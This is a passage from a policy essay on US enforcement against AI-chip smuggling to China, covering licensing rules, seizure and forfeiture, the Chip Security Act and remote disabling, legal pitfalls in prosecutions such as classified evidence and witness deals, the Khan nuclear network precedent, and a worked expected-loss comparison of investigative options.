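The known cases give a rough idea of which sales the rule would have caught:

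| Case | Where the chips were supposed to stay | Licence needed under the new rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Aperia | Singapore | Yes |
| Failed 750-server order | Thailand | Yes, for the 600 servers with controlled chips |
| Operation Gatekeeper, first order | United States | No |
| Operation Gatekeeper, second order | Thailand | Yes |
| Keelung | Taiwan | No, though moving servers to Indonesia would need one |

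In several of the largest schemes, the rule would therefore have required suppliers to apply for a licence. It would have done less in the Keelung case, because people already hiding an illegal export to China would not have applied for a licence to move servers to Indonesia.

Smugglers can also move to places such as Japan, Taiwan or India, where sales still generally need no licence unless the buyer has a Chinese parent company. Moving takes time, because a network needs new companies, warehouses and freight agents. But some of the Keelung servers had already gone through Japan, so smugglers would not have to set up everything from scratch.

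The exemption for companies with an American parent lets large US cloud providers keep building data centres in Malaysia without a licence for each delivery, provided someone files the required reports. A front company might try to use the exemption by registering a parent in Delaware or Texas. It would not qualify if its real parent were Chinese, but the supplier would have to discover who the real parent was, and Hsu's company in Houston fooled Lenovo about who would use the chips.

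Lawful local buyers bear most of the cost. An executive order sets a 90-day limit for deciding on licence applications, but the clock can stop while officials wait for information. If each of the 2,400 H100s in the $120 million order would rent for $2 an hour, a 90-day delay would cost the buyer about $10 million in rent. A Malaysian cloud company also competes with American rivals that do not need a licence, and some customers may choose an American firm because it can promise a delivery date.

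The rule may affect diplomacy too. BIS warns that Commerce will monitor countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, stricter export rules or Entity List designations. Singapore replied that it does not condone companies using their links with the country to get round other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, 2026). AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reports that Singapore's ministries were studying the details. A government that fears trade penalties has a reason to act against smugglers, but it may hesitate to report a diversion that Washington could use against it.

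BIS could reduce these burdens by giving faster approval to buyers who accept inspections and keep a list of their chips. That would require many more licensing officers and inspectors. Without them, BIS will have to choose between long delays and approving applications it has barely checked, which might give a front company a real licence.

### Seizing the chips

Seizing the chips immediately stops the buyer from using them, which a fine or an arrest does not. A law dating from 1917 lets officers seize goods if they have probable cause to believe that someone is about to export them illegally. To keep the goods permanently, the government needs forfeiture, which transfers ownership to it.

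Prosecutors can seek criminal forfeiture of the chips after a conviction, or file a civil case against the chips themselves, which does not require a conviction. A civil case is useful when the owner has fled to China. It also means that a smuggler who wants the chips back has to come forward and explain where they came from. But a company that bought the chips honestly may lose the use of them for months while the court decides.

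Forfeiture can reach goods in another country if that country cooperates. In 2021 the Iranian airline Mahan Air, which was under a BIS denial order, transferred a Boeing 747 to a Venezuelan cargo company without permission. Argentina grounded the aircraft in June 2022, an American court ordered its forfeiture in 2023, and it arrived in Florida in February 2024. The case involved a transfer between two foreign companies, much like the resale of Nvidia servers in Malaysia. If recovering a server also took 20 months, the United States would still have kept it from China, but the chips would have lost much of their resale value.

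### General Prohibition Ten

BIS can make it illegal for other people to deal with diverted chips that it cannot seize. General Prohibition Ten, the rule behind BIS's list of Russian aircraft, covers buying, selling, using and servicing an item, and it applies even if the export violation is only about to occur. A repair company in Singapore could therefore break US law by fixing an H100 that it knew someone had smuggled to China.

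The prohibition also affects honest companies that discover a past violation. A data-centre operator who learns that an earlier owner transferred its chips illegally may need BIS's permission to keep using them. Self-disclosure does not replace that permission.

BIS sometimes avoids such disruption. Its 31 May guidance on chips bought by Chinese-owned companies (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) allows genuine data-centre operators who otherwise follow the rules to keep using or servicing those chips "until further notice". An abrupt ban could have shut down computing for many customers who had nothing to do with the original sale. But BIS can withdraw this permission later, which makes it harder for operators to plan.

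In May 2025 BIS used the same prohibition against Huawei's Ascend AI chips. It warned that companies using the chips could face penalties, because the chips' designers or manufacturers had probably broken US export rules. China's government objected and threatened action against anyone who helped enforce the American measures. A multinational company could therefore face legal trouble in the United States for using the chips and in China for refusing to use them.

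### Refusing service

Nvidia says it provides no service, support or updates for diverted products. This can make smuggled servers less attractive, since a large data centre needs spare parts and technical help. But refusing service works only if Nvidia recognises the chip. A buyer can also ask a friendly company abroad to request help in its own name.

China also has an independent repair industry. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen were repairing restricted Nvidia chips, one of which fixed up to 500 a month. Refusing service raises the cost of running smuggled chips but seems unlikely to stop most of them from working.

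BIS could give Nvidia the serial numbers of missing chips. Nvidia and its service partners could then refuse to repair them and report anyone who asked. A repair request might reveal where the chips are, and BIS would not have to publish its evidence.

### The Chip Security Act

Nvidia could also build new chips that help detect diversion. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal whether someone has diverted them. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster led a House version.

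Under the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, the Commerce Secretary could accept a remote location check, other software or hardware measures, or periodic inspections of the buyer's premises. The secretary would have to impose a requirement within a year of the bill becoming law, using techniques that were feasible when it became law.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a post by a blogger with no legal training, makes two sensible criticisms of the Act. Inspections should be random or at very short notice, because a company that knows the date can prepare. And a year is a long time when AI is advancing so quickly, though Commerce could act sooner. A rule for new exports would also not reach the chips already in China.

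The bill is closer to passing than it was in the summer. Senator Scott endorsed the chip measures on the day of Huang's testimony (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which contains three of the measures. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the House could vote that week and that the measures had gained momentum from the Megaspeed scandal.

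AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report, lists the Chip Security Act among three acts added to the House defence bill. The other two are the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more say over chip sales to China, and the Match Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass all three within days. As of 9 December, the Chip Security Act was not law, and the defence bill still needed approval from both chambers and the president.

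Nvidia may view the technology more favourably in private than the industry does in public. Newsroom America cites a November 2026 *MIT Technology Review* report that the company had told Foster the tracking requirements were technically feasible. Customers might still not trust the chips, which is a stronger objection than technical difficulty.

### Remote disabling and the question of trust

A location check only indicates where a chip might be. Some proposals would also let the manufacturer or a government stop a diverted chip from working. In one design, the chip needs a digitally signed permit that expires after, say, 30 days, and it slows down or stops if the permit isn't renewed. Renewal could also require passing a location check, so a chip in Shenzhen would eventually stop working.

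Remote disabling already works for some other machines. In 2022 Russian troops took farm equipment worth about $5 million from a John Deere dealer in Ukraine, and some of it ended up in Chechnya. The dealer tracked the machines and locked them remotely, so nobody could drive them, though thieves could still sell the parts.

A similar control over AI chips would create serious risks. An attacker who stole the key for signing permits, or broke into the system that issues them, might be able to shut down data centres around the world. The system could also stop chips by mistake. If it wrongly stopped 0.1% of the chips in a cluster of 10,000, those ten failures could interrupt a training job running on all of them. Foreign customers would also have to consider whether a later American government might use the control in an unrelated trade dispute.

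China has already used this fear against Nvidia. The H20 was a less powerful chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The US government blocked its sale in April 2025 and said in July that it would allow sales again. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in the H20. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and American experts' claims that Nvidia already had the technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely.

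Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches and argued that they never should. It pointed to the Clipper chip, a 1990s American device that encrypted phone calls but gave the government a way to listen in. Researchers found a flaw in it, and the project failed. Chinese officials published no technical evidence against Nvidia's H20 chip, but they discouraged companies from buying it.

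Supporters of chip security can reply that Beijing had other reasons to reject the H20. It wants Chinese companies to use domestic chips, and would probably have looked for ways to discourage imports even without the American bill. But the objection remains, because buyers in Malaysia or Brazil may have the same fears without sharing Beijing's motive.

A location check does not need a kill switch, a command that stops the chip from working. Nvidia could limit the software to answering a signed message, publish the code for outside experts to examine, and let the owner see every request. If a customer's chips failed to answer, BIS could send an inspector or refuse that customer's next licence.

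This would give up the ability to disable chips that had already reached China. But lawful customers would have much less to fear from a mistake or a stolen key, since a false alarm would lead to questions instead of a shutdown. Buyers would still have to trust that Nvidia had installed the code it published and would not add a disabling command in a later update. Independent tests could help them trust Nvidia, but Congress would also have to refrain from asking for such a command.

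## Which early decisions close off later ones?

BIS can combine many of its tools in one case, but some work only if they are used first. After arresting a broker, for example, agents cannot easily go back to secret surveillance. Other early choices matter only years later, when a judge asks how the investigation began or what officials promised a witness.

### Publicity cannot be withdrawn

A court can unseal charges quickly, but resealing them achieves little once reporters and smugglers have copies. Adding a company to the Entity List shows its managers that BIS was watching them, and they will still know that if BIS later removes the company.

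Even a journalist's question can make evidence disappear. The Wire China emailed a company called Shengda for its article on Operation Gatekeeper, the covert chip investigation centred on Houston. Shengda's English website then went offline, as did the site of Fortune Global, the Hong Kong logistics company that had paid the smuggler Alan Hsu a deposit. An archived copy of Fortune Global's site survived. Before it announces anything, BIS can copy websites and company registers, but not messages on a phone in Shenzhen.

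A mistaken accusation is also hard to undo. In May 2015 the FBI arrested Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University, and prosecutors accused him of sharing the design of an American device called a pocket heater with colleagues in China. Other physicists explained that the drawings he had sent showed a different device, and prosecutors dropped the case four months later. By then he had lost his post as interim head of department, and he later sued the government. A small server reseller that was wrongly accused could lose its bank and its suppliers before BIS corrected the error. A mistaken private letter does less damage, although a supplier that has dropped a customer because of one may not resume sales.

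A public announcement also commits the government to one version of events. If BIS announces that servers went to a military institute and later finds that they went to a games company, defence lawyers can use the change to cast doubt on the rest of its evidence. BIS can reduce this risk by announcing only the facts it needs for a warning.

### Classified evidence at trial

BIS can use an intelligence report to support a listing without publishing it, but a criminal trial is public, and the defendant has a right to challenge the evidence. The Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA) of 1980 governs how federal judges handle classified material in criminal cases. Congress passed it partly to stop "graymail", in which a defendant threatens to reveal secrets in court unless prosecutors drop the charges.

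CIPA does not reduce the defendant's right to a fair trial. It makes the judge settle disputes about secrets before the trial, so that prosecutors know what they will have to reveal and can decide whether to continue. Suppose an intelligence agency intercepted a message in which a broker in Shenzhen boasts of having deceived a Californian seller about where some servers were going. The message would help the seller's defence, so prosecutors could not simply leave it in a file. The case would proceed roughly as follows:

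1. Prosecutors show the message to the judge without the defence present. They can ask to delete parts of it, or to give the defence a summary or a written admission of the relevant facts.
2. The defence tells the court before the trial which classified information it expects to reveal. Its lawyers normally need security clearance to see such material.
3. The judge holds a hearing, usually closed to the public, and decides what the defence may use.
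4. Prosecutors can propose a substitute, for example a statement that the broker told someone the seller did not know the destination. The judge accepts it if it gives the seller substantially the same ability to mount a defence.
5. If the judge rejects the substitute, the Attorney General can still refuse to release the message. The judge then normally dismisses the charges, unless a smaller remedy would be fair, such as dropping one count or excluding a witness's testimony.

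Prosecutors can appeal against the judge's rulings before the trial, which protects the secret in the meantime but may add months.

The prosecution of Thomas Drake, a former official at the National Security Agency, shows how protecting classified evidence can weaken a case. In 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten felonies, including illegally keeping classified documents. The judge found some of their proposed substitutes for classified evidence inadequate. Prosecutors decided not to reveal the originals and dropped all ten charges in June 2011, and Drake pleaded guilty to a minor computer offence.

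To use secret evidence against a defendant, prosecutors generally have to put it before the jury in some form. They also have to notify the defendant if they plan to use material from foreign-intelligence surveillance. When prosecutors gave Huawei such a notice in April 2019, the company learned that the government had monitored somebody connected with the case.

Investigators can avoid much of this by using a secret lead to find ordinary evidence. If an intelligence report mentions a pallet in New Jersey, customs officers can inspect it, and prosecutors can use their photographs as evidence without the report. Some agencies have gone further and hidden the original lead from the court, a practice called "parallel construction". If an agent swears that an inspection was random when it was not, the judge may throw out the evidence and doubt everything else the agent says.

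Investigators need to look for unclassified evidence before the government takes any public action. If BIS lists a front company based on a classified report, the company's owners may destroy the bank records and emails that could have replaced the report at trial. The listing would remain, but prosecutors might be unable to bring a case without exposing the intelligence source.

### Promises to witnesses

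Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors must give the defence evidence that favours the defendant. In *Giglio v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court applied this duty to deals with witnesses. One prosecutor had promised the main witness that he would not face charges if he testified. A different prosecutor, who did not know about the promise, handled the trial and told the jury that there had been none. The Court ordered a new trial because a promise by one prosecutor counts as a promise by the government.

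A chip investigation may involve BIS, the FBI, Homeland Security Investigations and prosecutors in several cities, so one official can easily make a promise to a witness that the others don't know about. For example, a BIS agent might casually assure a warehouse worker that nobody will charge him. If prosecutors later call the worker as a witness without knowing about the assurance, a court could overturn the conviction years after the trial. Agents can reduce the risk by keeping a written record of every offer and leaving promises about charges to prosecutors.

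Rewards for witnesses need the same care. In *United States v. Bagley* (1985), agents had signed contracts to pay two witnesses for information, and the defence did not find out until after the trial. The Supreme Court held that failing to disclose such evidence overturns a conviction if there is a reasonable probability that disclosure would have changed the result. If Congress passes the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, an insider could gain up to 30% of a large penalty. The insider could still testify, but the jury would almost certainly hear about the money.

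The government may be unable to keep a promise of anonymity to an informant. It can normally withhold an informant's name, but *Roviaro v. United States* (1957) requires it to identify one whose evidence is important to a fair defence, or risk losing the case. The government will probably have to name an informant who negotiated the sale with the defendant, but probably not one who only told BIS which warehouse to watch.

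Guilty pleas avoid some of these disclosures. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Ruiz* (2002) that prosecutors can make a plea agreement without first handing over material that would undermine their witnesses. A source may therefore stay hidden if every defendant pleads guilty, but BIS cannot count on that when it recruits the source.

Plea agreements also bind prosecutors. If they give a generous deal to a man they believe is a junior broker and then discover that he organised the whole network, they cannot cancel it for that reason alone. They can usually cancel it if he lied to them, and most agreements contain a term allowing this.

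Congress can restrict a prosecution too. It can compel witnesses to testify by granting them immunity, but prosecutors then can't use that testimony, or evidence derived from it, against those witnesses. In 1989 a jury convicted Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, after he had testified under immunity on national television. An appeals court set the convictions aside because the broadcasts might have influenced trial witnesses, and the prosecutor dropped the case. The same could happen if the Senate gave immunity to someone from Megaspeed before prosecutors had recorded what their own witnesses knew.

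A well-drafted deal with one defendant can preserve the option of using that defendant's admissions against another. Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief, signed a statement in 2021 as part of a deal that ended her prosecution. In June 2026 a US judge ruled that prosecutors could use her admissions against Huawei at a trial then due in September (Stanciuc 2026, *Huawei CFO’s admissions can be used against the company, US judge rules*). The United States gave up the chance to convict Meng but obtained evidence against the company.

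### Searches that lose evidence

If agents break constitutional rules during a search or an interview, a judge can exclude what they found and, in many cases, other evidence it led them to. EconoTimes counts 14 defendants in five US prosecutions over Nvidia equipment and reports that a court excluded key evidence in one of the five cases. The article does not say which case or why.

In 2012, agents took a laptop from Jae Shik Kim, a South Korean businessman, as he was leaving Los Angeles for South Korea. They copied its contents and searched them with forensic software. They had no warrant and relied on the government's broad power to search travellers at the border. Kim later faced charges of conspiring to sell aircraft technology to Iran, but Judge Amy Berman Jackson excluded the evidence because the search was "supported by so little suspicion of ongoing or imminent criminal activity"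 that it was unreasonable (Associated Press, *Court rules search of businessman's laptop at border 'unreasonable'*, 2015). Prosecutors then dropped the charges (Foster Global, *Laptop evidence suppressed, feds drop criminal case against businessman*).

The agents were already investigating Kim, so they could have applied for a warrant. A judge would then have tested their suspicions before the search instead of more than two years later. Chip investigators face the same temptation to search without a warrant, because brokers often pass through American airports with their phones and may not return.

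Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer accused of stealing AI trade secrets, won a narrower suppression ruling. More than a dozen armed FBI officers came to his home with a search warrant in January 2024. They put him in a car, removed his handcuffs, told him he was not under arrest and questioned him for about three hours, according to Courthouse News. They did not warn him of his right to silence. Judge Vince Chhabria excluded his statements but allowed the evidence from his phone and computers because Ding had given up his passwords voluntarily (MLex, *Judge suppresses statements made to FBI during interrogation of ex-Google engineer*, 2025). A jury convicted him in January 2026. The prosecution could proceed without his statements because its case rested on files, whereas the case against Kim depended heavily on the excluded laptop.

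A mistake about export law can put the evidence from a search at risk, even if agents had a warrant. In an Alaska case about a plan to export snow machines, Sergey Nefedov's lawyer argued that the government began its criminal investigation in the mistaken belief that Nefedov had broken export regulations (Muse, 2026, *Closing Argument Following Franks Hearing on Motion to Suppress Evidence*). A "Franks hearing", named after a 1978 Supreme Court case, examines whether an agent put a false statement in a warrant application deliberately or with reckless disregard for the truth. If so, the judge removes the statement and decides whether the rest of the application would still have justified the search. An honest mistake is not normally enough to exclude the evidence.

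Agents can make many such mistakes with the chip rules. Before the five-country rule, for example, an agent who swore that the sale of servers to a Malaysian-owned company was itself illegal would generally have been wrong, although a plan to send them on to China would have been a crime. BIS agents should therefore ask a licensing officer to confirm the chip's classification and the rule in force on the date of sale before they apply for a warrant.

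American courts are less likely to exclude evidence when foreign police search a foreign suspect's warehouse under their own law, because American constitutional protections against unreasonable searches generally do not cover a foreigner's property abroad. Prosecutors would still have to prove where the servers came from and who handled them, which is difficult if the local police kept poor records.

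### The guidance of 31 May 2026

When an agency tolerates a practice, companies sign contracts and build data centres that depend on it. BIS now faces this problem with chips that Chinese companies bought through subsidiaries outside China.

BIS began requiring licences for many of these sales in October 2023. In January 2025 the Biden administration included the requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, a much broader set of limits on global chip exports. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule. The administration did not make clear whether the licence requirement for Chinese subsidiaries still applied, according to *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours tougher controls on China. Orders from Southeast Asia, where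 many of the subsidiaries operate, surged over the following year.

The guidance of 31 May 2026 ended that uncertainty by confirming the requirement. It also let genuine data-centre operators keep using chips they had bought without a licence.

FDD treats the guidance as an admission that American firms had sold chips illegally. That inference is reasonable, because nobody would need permission to keep using chips if all the sales had been lawful. But the guidance doesn't show how many chips were involved, or that the sellers knew they needed a licence. Some of the growth in Southeast Asian orders came from buyers with no Chinese owner.

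The year of uncertainty has probably damaged any criminal case over these sales. A seller that read the May 2025 announcement can say it honestly believed the requirement had lapsed, and so did not act wilfully. That argument would fail if emails showed that its lawyers had concluded a licence was still necessary. A civil penalty remains possible, but the seller can object that the government did not give it fair notice of the rule, and BIS may prefer to avoid an argument about its own silence.

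The written permission limits BIS's enforcement options more than the earlier silence did. Courts generally do not allow the government to convict someone who reasonably relied on an official's assurance that an act was legal. BIS could therefore hardly punish an eligible operator for using the chips in the summer of 2026. It can still withdraw the permission for future use, and FDD wants Commerce to begin revoking Chinese firms' access to the chips.

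That will become more disruptive as operators sign up more customers. If a company planned to use the $120 million of servers described earlier for five years but had to switch them off after one, it would lose the use of $96 million worth of equipment, assuming the servers' value falls evenly. It would also have to break contracts with customers who had no part in the purchase. BIS could have limited this problem by giving the permission an end date or by making it conditional on operators registering their serial numbers. It could still add either condition.

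### The Houston dispute over White House records

A policy change can disrupt a trial even if it does not make the defendant's conduct legal. On 8 December 2025, prosecutors in Houston announced the Gatekeeper charges against Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong. The Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* described the export of H100 and H200 chips to China as "strictly prohibited". Hours later, President Trump wrote on Truth Social that he would let Nvidia ship H200s to vetted customers in China, with the US government receiving 25% of the revenue.

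Hsu's second order from Lenovo was for 1,600 H200s and 800 H100s, according to The Wire China. Two-thirds of the chips were H200s, the model that the president had just agreed to let Nvidia sell.

The announcement should not have mattered much legally. The complaint by the BIS agent Fox (2025) charges Yuan with conspiracy from November 2023 to 28 November 2025, ten days before the president's post. The chips were relabelled as adapters and exported without a licence, and the new policy applied only to vetted buyers. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Hark* (1944) that the government can prosecute someone for breaking a regulation even after revoking it.

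Lawyers for one defendant nevertheless argued that more information about Trump's discussions with Nvidia and China might prove their client's innocence. In early June 2026 Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors to give the defence unpublished presidential material about the relaxed restrictions. He wanted them to look for any presidential policy that "tangentially or otherwise" affected enforcement of the laws in the case. He indicated he would dismiss the charges if they did not comply, Bloomberg Tax reports.

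The dispute was about who counts as part of the prosecution. Prosecutors must search for evidence that helps the defence in their own files and in those of agencies that worked on the case, such as BIS and the FBI, but they do not normally have to search the whole government. Hoyt reasoned that the president and the Justice Department together form the branch that prosecutes defendants, so prosecutors would have to search White House files in any federal case. The defence had made a narrower argument, based on how closely Trump controls the department.

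The order was also vague about which records Hoyt wanted. The following week, the Justice Department asked him to reconsider and argued that the communications were privileged, meaning the president could keep them confidential.

Most of these records probably could not have helped the defendants. Wilfulness depends on what Yuan and Gong believed when they acted, and they could not have relied on private White House conversations they knew nothing about. A record would be more relevant if it showed that officials had secretly decided in early 2025 to permit such exports, but no public evidence suggests they did.

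Late on 15 June, the day the trial was due to begin, Hoyt reversed himself. In one paragraph at the end of an order delaying the trial, he found that prosecutors had met their obligations without producing the White House communications, according to Bloomberg Government. It reports that the decision settles the matter "at least for now".

If Hoyt had dismissed the case, prosecutors would probably have appealed and had a fair chance of success. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court above him, has overturned several of his rulings in foreign-bribery cases, including one that excluded evidence, according to Sidley's *Back Before the Fifth Circuit* (2026). Those cases concerned different law, but they show that the Fifth Circuit is willing to correct him. An appeal would still have taken months, during which witnesses' memories would have faded.

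Hoyt postponed the trial without setting a new date. On 1 December 2026 EconoTimes still described the Houston accusations as allegations. The defence has lost its bid for the White House records, but jurors may still wonder why the government wants to imprison people over chips that Nvidia can now sell to China under licence. Liz Cannon, who used to supervise export-control cases at the Justice Department, told Bloomberg Tax that prosecutors might need to call a Commerce licensing officer to explain that the president's comments did not change the policy in force at the time. She also expects the argument about White House control of prosecutions to come up again in other cases, even if courts reject Hoyt's version of it.

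Prosecutors cannot stop a president from changing export policy, but they can prepare for it. A case built on false labels and invented customers is easier to defend after a policy change than one that relies on how dangerous the chips are. The Justice Department could also have asked the White House about upcoming announcements before deciding when to make its own.

### The Khan network

The best-known precedent for letting a smuggling network keep operating is the case of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In the early 1970s he worked for a Dutch company that helped develop centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for power stations or bombs. He took centrifuge designs to Pakistan and used European suppliers to build its enrichment programme. From the late 1980s, his network sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

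Western governments had several early chances to stop A. Q. Khan. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the Netherlands had considered arresting Khan in 1975 and 1986, but that the CIA had asked it to let him go so the agency could watch him. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983 of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because he had not properly received the summons. By then he was powerful in Pakistan, which would not hand him over.

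The CIA's most valuable sources were the Tinners, a family of Swiss engineers. Friedrich Tinner had known Khan since the 1970s, and his sons Urs and Marco joined the business. Urs helped run a factory in Malaysia that made centrifuge parts for Libya. By most accounts the CIA recruited him around 2000, and his father and brother also cooperated. The New York Times reported in 2008 that the agency had paid the family as much as $10 million.

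Their information helped the United States and its allies to act at a useful moment, when Libya was already in secret talks with Washington and London. In October 2003 officials had a German-owned ship, the BBC China, diverted to the Italian port of Taranto, where they removed five containers of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. In December Libya announced that it would give up its weapons programmes. They missed another container on the ship, which reached Libya a few months after the seizure, and Libyan officials reported it themselves.

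Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Pakistan confined him to his home for about five years but never let American investigators question him. The United States had waited until it understood much of the network, but no foreign court could reach Khan, who led it.

The arrangement with the Tinners also limited Switzerland's options. German police arrested Urs in October 2004 and sent him to Switzerland, where police arrested his father and brother the following year. A trial could have revealed their work for the CIA. In 2007 the Swiss government refused to allow an investigation into whether the family had illegally worked for a foreign intelligence service, and ordered much of the evidence destroyed. It explained in May 2008 that the files included nuclear weapon designs and could be dangerous in the wrong hands.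 Critics suspected that it also wanted to protect the CIA, because officials could have locked up the designs and kept the rest.

Prosecutors later found copies of some of the papers. In 2012, under a shortened procedure that avoided a full trial, the Tinners admitted breaking Swiss export law. Urs received 50 months in prison and Marco 41, about as long as each had already spent in custody, and their father received a suspended sentence. None of them went back to prison, and no court heard a full account of what they had done for Khan or the CIA.

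A similar problem arose in Germany, where the first trial of Gotthard Lerch, an engineer accused of supplying the network's Libyan project, collapsed in 2006 in a dispute over evidence that the defence had not received. He was convicted in 2008 after a negotiated confession.

The CIA's decision to wait before acting against A.Q. Khan is easier to defend in 2000 than in 1975. By 2000 the CIA had sources inside his network and knew of a customer whose nuclear programme it could still stop. In 1975 police in Europe could have arrested Khan, and letting him go gave him decades to spread nuclear technology. However, he had already taken some of the designs, and nobody can know how far Pakistan would have got without him.

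Chip smugglers do less lasting damage than nuclear smugglers, because a buyer cannot copy an H100 the way Libya could copy a centrifuge drawing. BIS can also estimate how many chips it would lose by waiting. The legal problems from nuclear cases apply more directly to chips. If an intelligence agency recruits a chip broker in Malaysia, the host country's prosecutors may later charge the broker without knowing about the arrangement. Washington would then have to expose its source, ask a friendly government to weaken its own case, or let the source go to prison. The agency should decide which of these outcomes it could accept before recruiting someone abroad.

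### What each first move leaves open

The table compares common first moves. Many of the limits are practical, and luck can overcome some of them. For example, a suspect who has read about the charges may travel anyway.

| First move | Leaves open | Makes harder | Rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private warning to a supplier | Listing, seizure and charges | Secret surveillance, if the supplier alerts the customer | Little, unless it leaks |
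| Lead to a foreign government | US listing and charges | Choosing the date of raids and arrests | Keeping the lead within the US government |
| Secretly following a shipment | Arrests, charges and later publicity | Explaining the delay if the chips escape | In practice, recovering chips that reach China |
| Deal with an insider | Charges against more senior people | Keeping the source anonymous at a trial | Charges that prosecutors promised not to bring, unless the insider breaks the deal |
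| Sealed charges | Arrest when the suspect travels | Warning exporters about the suspect | Little, until the court unseals them |
| Listing or denial order | Fines, charges and seizure | Finding intact records and arresting people abroad | Surprise |
| Open seizure of the chips | Forfeiture and charges | Identifying the final buyer | Following those chips any further |
| Civil settlement with a supplier | Audits, and criminal charges unless Justice has agreed otherwise | Obtaining more evidence from the company than the settlement requires | Normally, a second civil penalty for the same violations |
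| Written permission to keep using chips | Withdrawal for the future, and civil action against the seller | A sudden shutdown | Punishing eligible operators for use while the permission lasts |
| Waiting for more evidence | Every other move, at first | Finding records and stopping the next shipment | Charges over violations older than the time limit |

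## How could an agency compare the options in one case?

BIS can estimate how many chips would reach China after each possible first move, then compare the totals. The example below does this for a single smuggling network, using invented numbers because there are no public figures for how often covert investigations succeed or how long smugglers stop after a listing.

### Three responses to one network

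Suppose BIS discovers a network that sends 250 servers a month to China, each with eight chips, or 2,000 chips a month. If officials do nothing, the network will deliver 6,000 servers over the 24 months they are considering.

BIS could disclose the diversion at once by putting the network's front companies on the Entity List. The trade would stop for four months, then resume at 60% of its old volume, because smugglers can replace a listed company.

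It could instead follow the shipments secretly for three months, while the servers still reach China. There is a 70% chance that agents identify the main organisers and break up much of the network. The trade then stops for 12 months and resumes at 30% of its previous level. Otherwise, the smugglers discover the surveillance at the end of the three months, pause for two months and resume at 80%.

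The last option is to recruit someone inside the network. There is a 40% chance that this person agrees and, after six months, provides enough evidence to cut the trade to 10%. If the person refuses, they warn the others immediately, and the network pauses for two months and then resumes at 80%.

| Response | Outcome | Chance | Servers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Trade continues | 100% | 24 × 250 = 6,000 |
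| Disclosure | Four-month halt, then 60% | 100% | 20 × 150 = 3,000 |
| Following | Succeeds | 70% | 3 × 250 + 9 × 75 = 1,425 |
| Following | Smugglers discover it | 30% | 3 × 250 + 19 × 200 = 4,550 |
| Recruiting | Succeeds | 40% | 6 × 250 + 18 × 25 = 1,950 |
| Recruiting | Person warns the network | 60% | 22 × 200 = 4,400 |

The expected loss is the average over many similar cases. It is 0.7 × 1,425 + 0.3 × 4,550 = 2,362.5 servers for following and 0.4 × 1,950 + 0.6 × 4,400 = 3,420 servers for recruiting. On these numbers, following is the best choice, and recruiting is worse than disclosure.

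However, the average for following the shipments includes a 30% chance that BIS loses 4,550 servers, which is 1,550 more than it would lose by disclosing. Officials who expect Congress to judge them on this one case may prefer the certain loss of 3,000.

### Break-even success rates

Officials will rarely know the chance of success precisely, but they can work out how high it needs to be. If following succeeds with probability *p*, the expected loss is 4,550 − 3,125*p* servers. This equals the loss from disclosure when

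*p* = (4,550 − 3,000) / 3,125 = 0.496.

The same calculation for recruiting gives

*p* = (4,400 − 3,000) / 2,450 = 0.571.

Following is therefore better than disclosure if it is at least as likely to succeed as to fail. Investigators don't need to know whether the chance of success is 60% or 80%, because following is better in both cases. If they think the chance is somewhere between 40% and 60%, they cannot use this calculation to choose between the two options.

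Recruiting would need a success rate of about 83% to match the expected loss from following. The main reason is that even when recruiting succeeds, 1,500 of the 1,950 lost servers leave during the six months before the source's evidence has any effect.

### The value of being able to switch

So far, we have assumed that BIS chooses once and can't change its decision. Now suppose that after one month of following, agents can tell whether the smugglers will discover them. For example, a warehouse employee might report that someone has started searching the boxes for trackers.

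If the signs are bad, BIS discloses immediately. It has lost 250 servers in the first month. The trade then stops for four months and runs at 60% for the remaining 19, which adds 2,850 and brings the total to 3,100. If the signs are good, BIS carries on and loses 1,425. The expected loss falls to

0.7 × 1,425 + 0.3 × 3,100 = 1,927.5.

Being able to switch therefore saves 435 servers on average. Economists call this "option value", the value of being able to decide later with better information. BIS could justify paying for a second tracker or a contact at the warehouse if that gave it the warning.

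The option also lowers the break-even success rate for following from about 50% to about 6%, because disclosing after a month loses only 100 more servers than disclosing today. Disclosing first and following later does not work, because a network that has just seen its companies listed will be looking for surveillance. The option is worth less if a promise to a witness or another legal commitment prevents BIS from changing course.

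Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem. *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (2021), a paper on computer security, gives the general rule, which is to compare at each step the expected reward from stopping now with the expected reward from continuing, including the value of being able to decide again later. In the example, if the signs are bad after one month, disclosing would lose another 2,850 servers and continuing would lose another 4,300. If the signs are good, continuing would lose only 1,175.

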